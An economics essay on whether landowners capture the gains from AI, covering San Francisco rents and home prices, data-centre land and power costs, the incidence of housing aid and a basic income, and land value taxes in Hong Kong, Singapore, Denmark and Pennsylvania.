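The median price of a home sold in San Francisco rose 25% in a year, according to the estate agency Compass, cited by Ludden. The increases so far are mostly in a few expensive neighbourhoods, and 44 homes sold in June for at least $1 million over the asking price. Bidding like that takes more than salaries. Hong cites an estimate by the property company Redfin that current and former employees of OpenAI could have about $135 billion in shares after tax, and those of Anthropic another $63 billion. Together, these shares would equal nearly a third of the value of all housing in the San Francisco metropolitan area, as Redfin defines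 it.

*Cash to Spend* (Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida, 2023) used California house sales from the 1990s to 2017 to compare homes near the headquarters of companies newly listed on the stock market with homes farther away. Prices near the headquarters rose more, but only by around 1% for a typical listing. *Local Economic Spillover Effects of Stock Market Listings* (Butler, Fauver and Spyridopoulos, 2019) also found gains in local property markets, as well as in jobs and consumer spending.

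Most companies in these studies were tiny compared with today's AI companies. Anthropic filed for a listing in October that could value it at up to $2 trillion, La Vie Zine reports. Multiplying the 1% effect by the difference in size would greatly overstate it, because someone with $50 million doesn't buy 50 times as many houses as someone with $1 million. The studies support the direction of the effect and make it more plausible that shares account for much of the rise at the top of San Francisco's market.

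The listings may add less to prices than sellers hope, because people who expect a windfall, and people who want to buy before the windfalls arrive, are already bidding. Expected demand is again being capitalised into prices, so whether today's prices last depends on how AI companies' shares perform after the listings. If the shares do badly, recent buyers will have paid for demand that never comes.

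### The gain to owners compared with the size of AI

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the AI industry's gain is going to San Francisco's landlords and homeowners. If two thirds of the city's roughly 826,000 residents rent, with 2.3 people to a home, there are about 240,000 rented homes.

A low estimate of the extra rent is $0.5 billion a year. It assumes that a third of the 240,000 tenant households pay the new market rent, while rent control or existing leases protect the rest. Apartment List's median rose by about $500 a month, so those 80,000 households each pay about $6,000 more a year. A high estimate is $2.6 billion a year, which assumes that all 240,000 households pay Zumper's increase of $920 a month. Landlords can't be collecting that much now, but they would collect roughly that amount if rents stayed at this level until every tenant had moved.

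If $198 billion is nearly a third of the value of the area's housing, as in Redfin's comparison, all of it is worth a little over $600 billion. According to Hong, Compass estimates that prices of single-family homes in the city rose 17%, and its median for all homes sold rose 25%. Applying those rates to the whole area gives a gain of $100 billion to $150 billion. This is too high, since prices rose fastest in a few neighbourhoods.

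OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $20 billion at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's was about $14 billion by February. Both companies have grown since, so the first two shares in the table would be lower with current figures.

| Gain to property owners | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rent, low estimate: $0.5 billion a year | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026: $34 billion a year | 1.4% |
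| Extra rent, high estimate: $2.6 billion a year | The same | 8% |
| Rise in home values: $100–150 billion | Possible value of Anthropic alone: $2 trillion | 5–8% |

All three shares are well under half, even though the estimates tend to overstate what property owners receive. The estimates also leave out every other AI company and customers' gains from using AI. Landlords near the industry would need to collect many times as much to capture most of its gains.

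Property owners appear to do much better when the comparison is with the industry's employees. A gain of $100 billion to $150 billion in home values is more than half of the $198 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic staff might have in shares. But most of the gain in home values is on paper. Redfin's June median price of $1.72 million, up 25% from a year earlier, implies an increase of $344,000 per home. If about 5,000 homes a year change hands in the city and each sells for that much more, sellers collect about $1.7 billion in additional cash. Other owners get no cash for now, and California's cap on property tax increases means that keeping their homes costs them little.

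Rent increases that amount to a small share of AI revenue can still burden tenants who don't work in AI. A nurse who has to move to another apartment in the city pays perhaps $6,000 to $11,000 more a year, and the boom may not have raised the nurse's salary at all.

### Land for data centres

Data centres need a lot of land and very few workers, so they affect land prices more than housing rents. The largest cluster in the world is in Northern Virginia, where a 97-acre site near Leesburg sold for $615 million in late 2025, or about $6.3 million an acre. That is roughly 25 times the 2024 average for data-centre land in American markets, which the property company Cushman & Wakefield put at about $244,000 an acre.

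In neighbouring Prince William County, owners of homes and small farms pooled their properties for the Digital Gateway, a data-centre project of about 2,100 acres, at reported prices of close to $1 million an acre. Nearly all of that value depended on planning permission. The county's board approved the project in December 2023, but a judge voided the approval in August 2025, which again made the land worth far less to a data-centre company.

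Even at record prices, land costs little compared with the data centres built on it. If the Leesburg site eventually holds 400 megawatts of data centres, they would cost $16 billion at the commonly quoted figure of about $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips. The land would be under 4% of the total, or about 0.15% at the 2024 average land price. The company also has to replace the chips every few years but buys the land only once, so the landowner's share of spending over the site's lifetime would be even smaller.

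The effect on neighbours' property is less clear. Researchers at George Mason University looked at home sales in Northern Virginia in 2023 and found that homes closer to data centres tended to sell for more. This may be because data centres and expensive homes are both near good roads and large employers, rather than because people like living beside data centres. Noise and new power lines may lower the value of nearby property, while the chance that a data-centre company will buy the land may raise it. Homebuilders who have to compete with data-centre companies for sites pay more.

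### Power or land

For most new data centres, electricity is harder to get than land. In 2024, Virginia's main utility, Dominion, warned that the largest new projects could wait up to seven years for a connection. That year, the state legislature's audit commission estimated that data centres would double Virginia's electricity demand within a decade if their growth were unconstrained. Companies have responded by building where they can get power. Meta is building its largest data centre on former farmland in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where the local utility agreed to build three gas-fired power plants to supply it. Louisiana had plenty of farmland, and its owners had no special bargaining power.

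The shortage of power creates its own economic rent, which goes mainly to the owners of power plants rather than to landowners. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states including Virginia, pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand and sets the price by auction. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, and then to about $330 for each of the next two years. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to data centres, including some not yet built. Most of the money goes to power plants that already existed and would have run anyway. The $9.3 billion is more than three times the high estimate of the extra rent that San Francisco's tenants pay in a year, and households across the region help pay it through their electricity bills.

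Landowners do get some of the rent from scarce power when their site already has a large grid connection. A company that can start running chips this year rather than in 2032 will pay heavily for such a site, which probably explains a large part of the price of land in Loudoun County, Virginia. But this advantage should fade as utilities build more power plants and lines, so owners of well-connected sites, like chip owners during a shortage, may collect very high rents for only a few years.

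### Whether these places will keep their pull

Location rent can fall quickly. San Francisco rents fell by about a quarter in 2020 once people no longer had to go to the office, even though the city's hills and climate had not changed. Rents took about five years to return to their previous level, not adjusted for inflation.

Landlords as a group did not lose from remote work, though. *Housing Demand and Remote Work* (2022), by John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland, compares areas with more and less remote work and attributes to it over half of the roughly 24% rise in American house prices between late 2019 and late 2021. People who worked at home wanted more space, and many could now look for it in cheaper places. Owners in central San Francisco lost rent, but owners elsewhere gained at least as much. Better technology for working at a distance therefore weakens the claim that landowners near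 AI companies will capture most of the gains more than it weakens the same claim about landowners nationally.

AI could also weaken the pull of such cities by doing some of what colleagues do for each other. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large company got about a fifth more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates. The benefit went mainly to junior engineers. If AI tools give that feedback instead, junior engineers have less reason to pay $4,430 a month to be near senior ones.

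In 2026, the companies with the best AI tools are still taking large offices in one of the most expensive cities in the world, and some start-ups there pay employees extra to live close to work. People in this industry may benefit from being near each other more through access to investors, job offers and unpublished ideas than through help with code, and AI has so far done little to replace that access. If that changes, rents could fall as fast as they did in 2020, and people who bought at 2026 prices would lose the most.

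## Whether landlords would take a cash dividend

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI often include a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. Landlords already charge about as much as they can without losing tenants to other homes, so a UBI would let them charge more only if tenants used it to outbid one another for homes, and tenants have many other uses for the money. The common objection that landlords would raise every rent by $500 if every tenant got another $500 a month should apply better to housing benefit, since tenants get it only to help pay rent. Economists have studied that kind of aid for decades.

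### Aid for rent

In the early 1990s, France opened its housing benefit to all low-income households, including students. The share of private tenants receiving it rose from 27% in 1989 to 44% in 1998. Fack (2006), in *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?*, compared the rents of the poorest quarter of households with those of the next quarter, before and after the reform. Each extra euro of benefit raised new claimants' rents by 78 cents. Fack attributes this to a housing supply that responds very little to rents. Many students used the benefit to leave their parents' homes, and builders didn't add enough flats for them.

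Builders did eventually respond. French housing benefits are €15 to €40 a month higher in most urban areas with more than 100,000 people. *The Long-Term Impact of Housing Subsidies on the Rental Sector* (Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien, 2022) compares places near that threshold from 1984 to 2016. For homes with one or two rooms, the higher benefit raised rents in the late 1990s but had no significant effect after 2000, and the number of one-room rentals grew. For homes with three or more rooms, supply didn't respond and rents stayed higher. Across the whole market, tenants who got no benefit also paid more.

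British studies found that landlords bore most of one round of housing benefit cuts and tenants bore most of another. In 1996 and 1997, the government lowered the maximum benefit for new claimants only. Gibbons and Manning (2006), in *The incidence of UK housing benefit*, compared new claimants with existing ones and found that landlords bore 60% to 66% of the cut through lower rents. In 2011 and 2012, the government cut benefits for about a million households. Brewer, Browne and colleagues (2019), in *The curious incidence of rent subsidies*, found that tenants bore about 90% of that cut. They could compare people who had already lost money with people who were about to, because the cut reached each existing claimant on a date that depended on the month their claim had begun.

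Brewer and colleagues think the difference comes from which tenants lost money. In their data, landlords bore more than a third of the cut for large families, tenants in central London and single people aged 25 to 34, whose benefits had been generous relative to their needs. A landlord may accept a lower rent from a single person in a one-bedroom flat, who can threaten to move to a shared house, but a family in the cheapest flat that fits it can't make that threat. The 1990s cuts fell on claimants whose rents were high for their household size, which fits this explanation.

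A 2015 Finnish reform raised the housing allowance by about €70 a month more for small flats than for medium-sized ones. *The Incidence of Housing Allowances* (Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, 2022) found that rents in new contracts for small flats rose by about 1 cent for each extra euro of allowance, with a standard error of 2.6 cents. Earlier Finnish studies had estimated increases of 33 to 70 cents, but an attempt to replicate the highest of those estimates failed.

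With an American housing voucher, the tenant pays a fixed fraction of income and the government pays the rest of the rent up to a ceiling, but most eligible households never get one. In *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing*, Scott Susin compared cities with many and few vouchers and estimated that vouchers had raised rents by 16% on average in the 90 largest metropolitan areas. If so, poor tenants without vouchers lost a lot of money to landlords. Edgar Olsen objected that rents in the high-voucher cities might have been rising faster anyway. Michael Eriksen and Amanda Ross, in *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing*, studied a sudden expansion of vouchers between 2000 and 2002 and found no effect on rents overall. Rents did rise for homes priced near the voucher ceiling, especially in cities where supply was inelastic.

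| Study | Change in aid | Effect on rent of one unit of aid |
|---|---|---|
| Fack | France, early 1990s: benefit opened to all poor households | 78 cents |
| Gibbons and Manning | Britain, 1996–97: cut for new claimants | 60–66 pence |
| Brewer and colleagues | Britain, 2011–12: cut for most claimants | about 10 pence |
| Eerola and colleagues | Finland, 2015: more for small flats | about 1 cent |

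### Why aid tied to rent leaks to landlords

Suppose a voucher holder pays $400 towards a rent of $1,000, and the government covers the rest for rents up to $1,100. If the landlord raises the rent to $1,100, the tenant still pays $400 and has no reason to object. If the government instead gives the tenant $600 in cash, the tenant pays the whole increase and can save $100 a month by moving to a similar flat that still costs $1,000.

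Collinson and Ganong (2018) studied changes to the rent ceiling for housing vouchers in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?* When the government raised the ceiling by $1 across a whole area, voucher holders' rents rose by about 46 cents over the next six years, and their homes and neighbourhoods hardly improved.

Many European tenants are closer to the cash recipient's position. Before the 2011 cuts, at least half of British recipients paid more in rent than they got in benefit, so they had to pay any further rent increase themselves. In Finland, the ceiling limited 83% of payments, but it applied less often to small flats after the reform, so it can't fully explain why rents for small flats stayed flat. Eerola and colleagues suggest that few recipients went looking for a small flat because moving is expensive and people often receive the allowance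 for only a short time.

Landlords also need to know who gets the money. The French research institute IPP points out that students are easy to identify and that most French landlords receive their tenants' benefit directly. In Britain, 80% of claimants received the money themselves. Landlords would all know about a universal dividend, but not how much of it a particular tenant was willing to spend on rent.

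In the 1970s, the American government tested a payment much closer to cash, a housing allowance offered to every eligible household in and around Green Bay, Wisconsin, and South Bend, Indiana. The amount depended on income and household size rather than the rent the tenant paid, although recipients had to live in homes that met a minimum standard. Market rents barely changed in either place, even though Green Bay had few empty homes. This is some of the best evidence against the objection because the programme covered whole housing markets, but only a minority of households received the money.

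### What people do with cash

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest recent American cash trial, which gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 spent $310 a month more than the comparison group, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*. OpenResearch, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports that $52 of the increase went on rent.

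Recipients got $950 more than the comparison group, so about 5 cents of each extra dollar went on rent. The true figure may be higher, because people forget some of what they spend. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this and estimates that recipients spent 56 to 74 cents of each dollar in total. If they underreported rent by the same proportion as everything else, about a tenth of the money went on rent. Part of that paid for bigger or better homes, so landlords did not gain all of it.

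The trial shows how much more recipients wanted to spend on housing, but it can't show what would happen to rents if everyone got the money. Suppose 500 of the recipients lived in an area with a million rented homes at an average of $1,300 a month. Together they would add $26,000 to monthly rents of $1.3 billion, or 0.002%. Even if the payments raised rents across the area, the comparison group would pay the higher rents too, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the increase. Running more small trials doesn't solve this problem. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 such pilots across 33 American states and the District of Columbia between 2017 and 2025.

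An experiment in rural Kenya was large enough to measure how cash payments affect local prices. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) describe it in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*. The charity GiveDirectly made one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages, and in some areas a larger fraction of villages received money. The payments were worth about 15% of the local economy's annual output, but prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Neighbours who got nothing also ended up spending more, because recipients bought from local businesses.

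This result makes it less likely that sellers in general would raise prices enough to cancel out a dividend, but it is much weaker evidence about rents. Kenyan shops and workshops could sell more without raising prices because they had spare capacity, which a city with no empty flats lacks. Few rural families in Kenya pay rent, since most own their homes.

Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund that invests some of the state's oil income. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states. It finds signs of higher prices, but the result is inconclusive because Alaska's inflation around 1982 was so unusual that no mix of states matched it. It also finds that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, and that jobs did better in industries that sell locally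 than in those that compete with other states. People therefore seem to have spent the money locally, which is also how a dividend would raise rents.

Minimum wage increases come closer to a market-wide test, since they raise the pay of many people in the same area at once. *From Workplace to Residence* (2022) compares American ZIP codes whose residents work under different minimum wages and estimates that landlords take about 10 cents of each extra dollar in the median ZIP code. When Chicago alone raises its minimum wage, landlords just outside the city take a larger share, because their tenants commute to the better-paid jobs but live where the policy doesn't apply. A higher minimum wage where people live seems to hold rents down a little, probably because it makes local shops and services more expensive.

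Ten cents is much less than the whole raise. The household formula gives the same figure with the earlier illustrative numbers and a supply elasticity of 1.8.

### Applying the formula to a national dividend

Suppose the government pays each of the roughly 135 million American households $6,000 a year, which would cost about $800 billion. The table uses three made-up households and the same income elasticity as before (0.8). Poorer households spend a larger fraction of their income on housing, so they also want to spend more of the dividend on it.

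| Household income | Spending on housing | Extra housing it wants at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $1,920 |
| $75,000 | $21,000 | $1,344 |
| $200,000 | $36,000 | $864 |

Together, the three households want 6% more housing. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.6 and the supply elasticity is 0.5, rents and home values rise 5.4%. Higher payments for existing housing absorb 21% of the dividend. The poorest household pays $653 more for the same home and keeps $5,347 for everything else. If the other two own their homes, the rest of the increase is imputed rent, so landlords collect less than 4% of the $18,000 paid out.

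This calculation treats housing as one market, where the prices of a cheap flat and a large house rise by the same percentage. But a uniform dividend raises a poor household's income by 20% and a rich household's by 3%, so demand grows fastest for the cheapest homes. If tenants can't move between the cheapest homes and other kinds, rents for the cheapest homes rise 14.5% and the poorest household loses $1,745 of its dividend, or 29%, to higher rent. In the worst case, where nobody can add cheap homes either, it loses $3,200, or 53%.

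The OpenResearch trial suggests these figures are too high. If all three households wanted to spend only a tenth of the dividend on housing, the absorbed share in the single market would be 9% instead of 21%. But recipients knew the payments would stop after three years, and someone with a permanent dividend would be more willing to lease a larger flat.

Another reason for caution, suggested by the French reform, is that a payment to each adult could let young people leave their parents' homes and let couples who live together for financial reasons separate. The trial would pick up some of this, but the formula assumes a fixed number of households. If the number of households rose by 2%, rents would rise by about another 1.8% at a supply elasticity of 0.5.

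### Taking the dividend somewhere cheaper

A uniform national dividend would pay people the same $6,000 wherever they live, unlike a salary at an AI company in San Francisco. In the two-city example, rents rose in the boom city because people moved there to earn more, and the dividend wouldn't give them that reason to move.

A one-bedroom flat costs about $4,430 a month in San Francisco and $2,000 in Oakland, a difference of roughly $29,000 a year. If San Francisco's landlords raised rents by the whole dividend and Oakland's didn't, the difference would grow to about $35,000. Some tenants would move to Oakland, and San Francisco landlords would have to lower rents to fill the empty flats. Retired people and others without a local job could move much farther.

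Landlords in cheaper places may gain if a dividend leads people to move there. In the New York model in *Universal Basic Income and the City* (Esmkhani, Favilukis and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2021), a $5,000 dividend funded from outside the city raises rents by 2.0% in Manhattan and 2.7% in the rest of the metropolitan area. Manhattan's share of the population falls by 5.6%, because commuting costs matter less to poorer households once they have more money, and more of them choose larger homes in the suburbs. How much landlords can raise rents therefore depends on whether cheaper places have empty homes or can build new ones. If supply responds only moderately everywhere, as Louie and colleagues found, moving will spread the rent increases around the country without eliminating them.

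Even with the monthly payments, some people in the trial couldn't save enough to move, according to OpenResearch's *Housing Access and Retention*. Others had a past eviction or debts that disqualified them, and many landlords wanted tenants to earn at least three times the rent. A dividend that people expect to last might count as income under that rule, and $500 a month would then qualify a tenant for about $167 more in rent.

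A payment that rises with local rents would weaken this limit on landlords. Congress.wiki's *Guaranteed Income Pilot Program Act of 2025* (2025) describes a bill that Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman introduced in October 2025. In a three-year trial, 10,000 adults would get a monthly payment equal to the fair market rent of a two-bedroom home in their ZIP code. With 10,000 recipients across the country, the trial would barely affect rents. But if everyone got such a payment, higher local rents would raise it too, and tenants would have much less reason to leave.

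There is a trade-off, because payments linked to local rents help poor people live in better neighbourhoods. Collinson and Ganong found that when the government tied voucher ceilings to neighbourhood rents, rather than raising the ceilings everywhere, voucher holders moved to areas with less crime and poverty. That works for a small programme whose recipients compete with many tenants who have no voucher.

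### Who pays for the dividend

The calculation so far assumes that nobody pays for the dividend. The philosopher Karl Widerquist points out in *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?* that a UBI goes to everyone but doesn't raise everyone's income, because the government has to raise taxes to fund it. People who pay more in extra tax than they receive from the UBI will have less money to bid for housing.

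The next table applies this to the three households, again treated as a single market with a supply elasticity of 0.5. The income tax takes 5.9% of each household's income, enough to pay for all three dividends. For the tax on AI profits, the assumption is that shareholders would have spent only 5 cents of each dollar on housing.

| Source of the money | Rise in rents | Extra rent for the poorest household | Absorbed share of the dividend |
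|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing, or money from outside the country | 5.4% | $653 | 21% |
| Tax on AI profits | 4.3% | $510 | 16% |
| Income tax | 1.1% | $138 | 4% |

The income tax takes $11,800 from the richest household, which then wants a smaller home. The other two households also pay the tax, which limits their extra demand for housing, and the richest household's reduced demand offsets about half of what remains. A tax on profits does less to hold down rents because the people who pay it are mostly rich and would have saved most of the money. Its effect would probably vary a lot by place. In San Francisco, where AI employees have been using their shares to bid for homes, a profits tax could lower prices while the dividend raised rents in poorer cities.

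Borrowing to fund the dividend takes no money from anyone today, so it leaves the extra demand in place. If the economy had no spare capacity, the borrowed money would also push up other prices and interest rates, and higher rates would discourage the construction that tenants need. AI could prevent much of the general inflation by increasing the supply of goods and services, but people would still bid for the same sites.

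Esmkhani and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model of New York, in which people make decisions about work, saving and where to live. Rents rise about 1.7% across the metropolitan area when outside money pays for the dividend. On a typical rent of about $2,430 a month, that is about $40, or roughly a tenth of the dividend. Rents fall 1% when a mix of wealth and corporate taxes pays for it, and 3% when an income tax does.

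Rents fall partly because people work and save less when taxes go up, which makes the city poorer, so the fall isn't all good for tenants. Average income falls 1.5% with the income tax. If people reduced their work less than the model assumes, rents would fall less or might rise slightly. The model is preliminary and fixes the city's population, so nobody moves to New York to collect the dividend or leaves to avoid the taxes.

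The corporate tax result is the most relevant to AI, but it depends on the assumption that the companies stay in the city and their owners live outside it. In a national scheme, many of the shareholders would live in the country and spend less there, though perhaps not much less on housing. A dividend paid for by a tax on land would work differently from all of these, because the government would take part of the money from the landowners who gain when rents rise.

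## Schemes that return land value to the public

A tax on land differs from other ways of paying for a dividend because, in standard theory, landlords can't add it to the rent. Suppose a plot rents for $10,000 a year. If any tenant would pay $12,000, the landlord would already be charging it. A $3,000 tax on the plot doesn't change what tenants will pay or the number of plots. The owner can't avoid the tax by leaving the plot empty.

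Unlike a tax on land, a tax on buildings makes new construction less profitable, so developers build less and rents rise until building is profitable again. Löffler and Siegloch (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Property Taxation*, studied 5,500 changes in German municipal property taxes, which fall on land and buildings together, and found that 83% of the burden was passed on to tenants through higher rents.

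### Who bears a land tax

Buyers of land care about the income left after tax, so a yearly tax lowers the price they will pay. If rents are steady:

```
land price = yearly rent / (return buyers require + tax rate)
```

The table uses the same $10,000 plot and assumes that buyers require a 5% return.

| Yearly tax, as % of land price | Land price | Tax collected | Share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
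| 0% | $200,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 1% | $167,000 | $1,700 | 17% |
| 2.5% | $133,000 | $3,300 | 33% |
| 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 20% | $40,000 | $8,000 | 80% |

Someone who buys the plot after the government announces a 5% tax pays $100,000 and keeps $5,000 a year after tax, which is the usual 5% return. Later owners pay the tax every year, but it has been capitalised into the lower price, which compensates them. Whoever owned the plot on the day of the announcement bears the whole cost, a loss of $100,000.

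The tenant still pays $10,000. A land tax on its own therefore makes land cheaper to buy but no cheaper to rent, and tenants gain only from what the government does with the money. If it uses the money to cut taxes on buildings, developers have a reason to build more, and rents should eventually fall.

### The Henry George theorem

In 1979, Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, a town's land rent exactly pays for its public spending. Economists call this the Henry George theorem.

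Suppose a town needs $50 million a year for its waterworks, roads and schools, however many people live there. More residents produce more, but each adds less than the one before because the amount of land is fixed. In the table, output is $2 million times the square root of the population. Each worker earns what the last resident adds, so wages total half of output and landowners get the other half.

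| Residents | Output | Land rent | Left per resident after public spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | $80 million | $40 million | $18,750 |
| 2,500 | $100 million | $50 million | $20,000 |
| 3,600 | $120 million | $60 million | $19,444 |

A new resident helps pay for the waterworks but crowds the land. At 2,500 residents the two effects balance, people are as well off as they can be, and land rent equals public spending. In general, if output is F(N) for N residents and public spending is G, the best size satisfies G = F(N) − N × F′(N), where the right-hand side is total output minus total wages.

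Land rents are sure to match a town's public spending only under strict conditions. The town must be the best size, its residents must be alike, and sharing public services must be their only reason for living together. The benefits of those services must also stop at the town's edge. San Francisco's rents come largely from companies wanting to be near one another, so they need not match what the city spends.

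Aldighieri (2026), in *Drawing the Line*, adds that a tax taking all of the land rent leaves people's decisions unchanged only if the effects of using a plot stay on that plot. For example, someone who owns two neighbouring plots and opens a popular restaurant on one raises the taxable value of the other, so the tax slightly discourages the restaurant.

### Governments that own the land

Hong Kong's government owns almost all of the territory's land and sells leases on it, mostly for 50 years. The sales raised about HK$165 billion in 2017–18, over a quarter of government revenue. In 2023–24, after the property market had weakened, they raised under HK$20 billion, less than 4%. Developers pay in advance for the growth in land value they expect, but leaseholders keep most of any further growth because the yearly charge is only 3% of a property's official rental value. An unexpected AI boom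 would therefore enrich leaseholders much more than the government.

The railway company MTR, which is mostly government-owned, recovers land value more directly. The government sells it building rights around new stations at the price the land would have without a railway. MTR builds the line, finds developers to put up flats and shops above the stations, and takes part of the profit. Robert Cervero and Jin Murakami found in 2009 that property development brought in 52% of MTR's revenue between 2001 and 2005, compared with 28% from the railway itself. They estimated the government's net financial return from MTR between 1980 and 2005 at about HK$140 billion.

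Hong Kong's private homes are still expensive. In 2024, the median home cost about 14 times the median household income, the highest ratio in that year's international survey by the research group Demographia. Homes occupy only about 7% of Hong Kong's land. Because the government depends on land sales, it has a reason not to release enough sites to bring prices down, although it also houses close to half of the population in public or subsidised flats.

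Singapore's government used cheap land to house most of the population. It owned about half the country's land at independence in 1965 and owns about 90% now. A 1966 law let it buy land compulsorily, and from 1973 it often paid well below the market price because the law tied compensation to land values on a fixed past date. Landowners of that period bore the cost, much as they would under a newly announced land tax. Parliament restored full market compensation in 2007.

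Nearly 80% of Singapore's residents live in flats that the Housing and Development Board built, and most of them own their flat on a 99-year lease. The board sells new flats below the market price, which has made housing cheaper for first-time buyers. But owners can usually resell at the market price after five years, and resale prices rose by about half between early 2020 and the end of 2024. The first buyers therefore keep much of the land value that the state gave up.

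Proceeds from selling other sites go into the national reserves. The government may spend up to half of the long-term return it expects on those reserves, and this pays for about a fifth of its budget, though much of the reserves didn't come from land. Both cities' systems have lasted for decades. Few other governments could copy them without first buying the land, at prices that already include the expected gains.

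### Denmark's yearly land tax

Denmark comes closest to what George proposed. It has had compulsory local land taxes since 1926 (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2017, *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*). Each municipality sets its own rate. Assessors value the land as if it had no buildings, then take off 20% (Skat, the Danish tax authority, *Introduction to property in Denmark*).

Denmark's land tax averaged about 2.4% after a 2007 reform. By the price formula, a tax at that rate should take about a third of land rent if buyers require a 5% return. The actual share was lower. A cap on yearly increases left owners in many municipalities paying less than the official rate, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Housing Taxation Agreement Stabilises House Prices* (2017). From 2011 the government also froze land assessments while it developed a new valuation system.

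The tax raised DKK 30.4 billion in 2023 and DKK 23.2 billion in 2024, according to Danmarks Statistik. The 2025 total was DKK 27.2 billion even with the tax on commercial buildings included (Danmarks Statistik, 2025), or under 3% of all Danish tax revenue.

The 2007 reform made it possible to test who bears the tax. It merged 237 municipalities into 65, and each new municipality had to choose a single land tax rate. The rate rose in 139 areas, by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and fell in 105 areas, by 0.26 points. Høj and colleagues compared 211,209 sales of single-family homes from 2001 to 2008 and found that in 2007 an extra yearly tax of 0.1% of a home's value lowered its price by about 4.3%. For a home worth DKK 2 million, an extra DKK 2,000 in tax a year lowered the price by about DKK 85,000. That drop fully compensates a buyer who discounts future money at 2.3% a year, which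 is close to real interest rates at the time. The result supports the theory that whoever owns the home when a tax increase is announced bears its full cost.

Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no effect on prices. They followed repeat home sales from 1995 to 2019 and compared neighbouring towns that had merged. Their estimates rule out full capitalisation unless buyers discount future taxes at 8% a year or more. They reproduced Høj and colleagues' result, but it disappeared once they excluded holiday homes and controlled for how many each area had. Prices in areas with many holiday homes had begun to move differently around the time of the reform.

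The later study has the better design, but the reform made capitalisation hard to measure. In Høj and colleagues' data, a typical change in the tax should have moved prices by under 3% even with full capitalisation, while Danish house prices boomed and crashed during those years.

Nielsson and colleagues suggest that rent control explains their result. About half of Danish households rent, and nearly all private rentals have controlled rents. The main types of control let landlords raise the rent when taxes go up. A tenant who pays less than the market rent can't avoid the increase by moving to a similar flat at the same price, so the tenant pays the full tax. Rent control doesn't easily explain why prices also held steady for single-family homes, most of which are owner-occupied, and Nielsson and colleagues regard that part of the explanation as speculative.

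The standard prediction that landlords, not tenants, bear a land tax holds only if landlords already charge market rent. Many tenants in San Francisco pay far less than that, so a land tax there could fall on them if the city let landlords pass it on.

Higher land tax rates also didn't lead to more building. Nielsson and colleagues found that undeveloped plots stayed empty about as often where the rate rose as where it fell. This fits the theory that a land tax doesn't affect the decision to build, because the owner owes the same amount either way, but it contradicts Georgists who expect the tax to bring idle land into use.

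New valuations that took effect in 2024 would have raised many bills sharply, but Parliament cut the rates of the land tax and of a separate tax on home values. The Local reports that existing owners also got a yearly deduction that keeps the change from raising their bills for as long as they own the home. The land tax has survived for a century, but politicians have repeatedly stopped it from keeping up with land values.

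### Pennsylvania's split rates

Some cities in Pennsylvania tax land at a higher rate than buildings. Pittsburgh began doing so in 1913, and in 1979 and 1980 it raised its rate on land to more than five times the rate on buildings. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found in 1997 that the value of building permits there was about 70% higher in the 1980s than its average over the previous two decades, while permit values fell in most comparable cities. They attributed much of the increase to a shortage of offices. They thought the land tax helped mainly by letting the city avoid raising other taxes that would have discouraged building.

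Spencer Banzhaf and Nathan Lavery compared places across Pennsylvania in a 2010 paper and found that split rates led to more homes on the same land rather than larger homes. Taxing land therefore seems to work where it replaces a tax on buildings. The split rates recovered little land value, though, because county and school taxes generally still treated land and buildings alike. It is also hard to say whether they made housing cheaper, since Pittsburgh was losing population and its homes were already cheap.

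Pittsburgh gave up the split rate in 2001, after a reassessment raised assessed land values steeply and owners protested. More than a dozen smaller Pennsylvania cities and towns still use one.

### Crossrail and Britain's development charges

London paid for part of Crossrail, the east–west railway that opened in 2022, with two levies. Since 2010, occupiers of larger business premises have paid an extra 2 pence per pound of their property's official rental value. Since 2012, developers have paid a charge on each square metre of new floor space. Of an original budget of roughly £15 billion, the business levy was to provide about £4 billion and developers about £0.6 billion.

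A 2012 forecast by the property consultancy GVA estimated that Crossrail would add £5.5 billion to the value of nearby property by 2021. The levies were to raise almost as much, but mostly from people other than the owners who gained. A large office in a part of London with no Crossrail station is charged the same rate as one next to a station, while people who already owned homes near the stations paid nothing. The levies have lasted because the city needs them to repay its Crossrail loans. They did nothing to lower housing costs, and a charge on new floor space can slightly discourage building.

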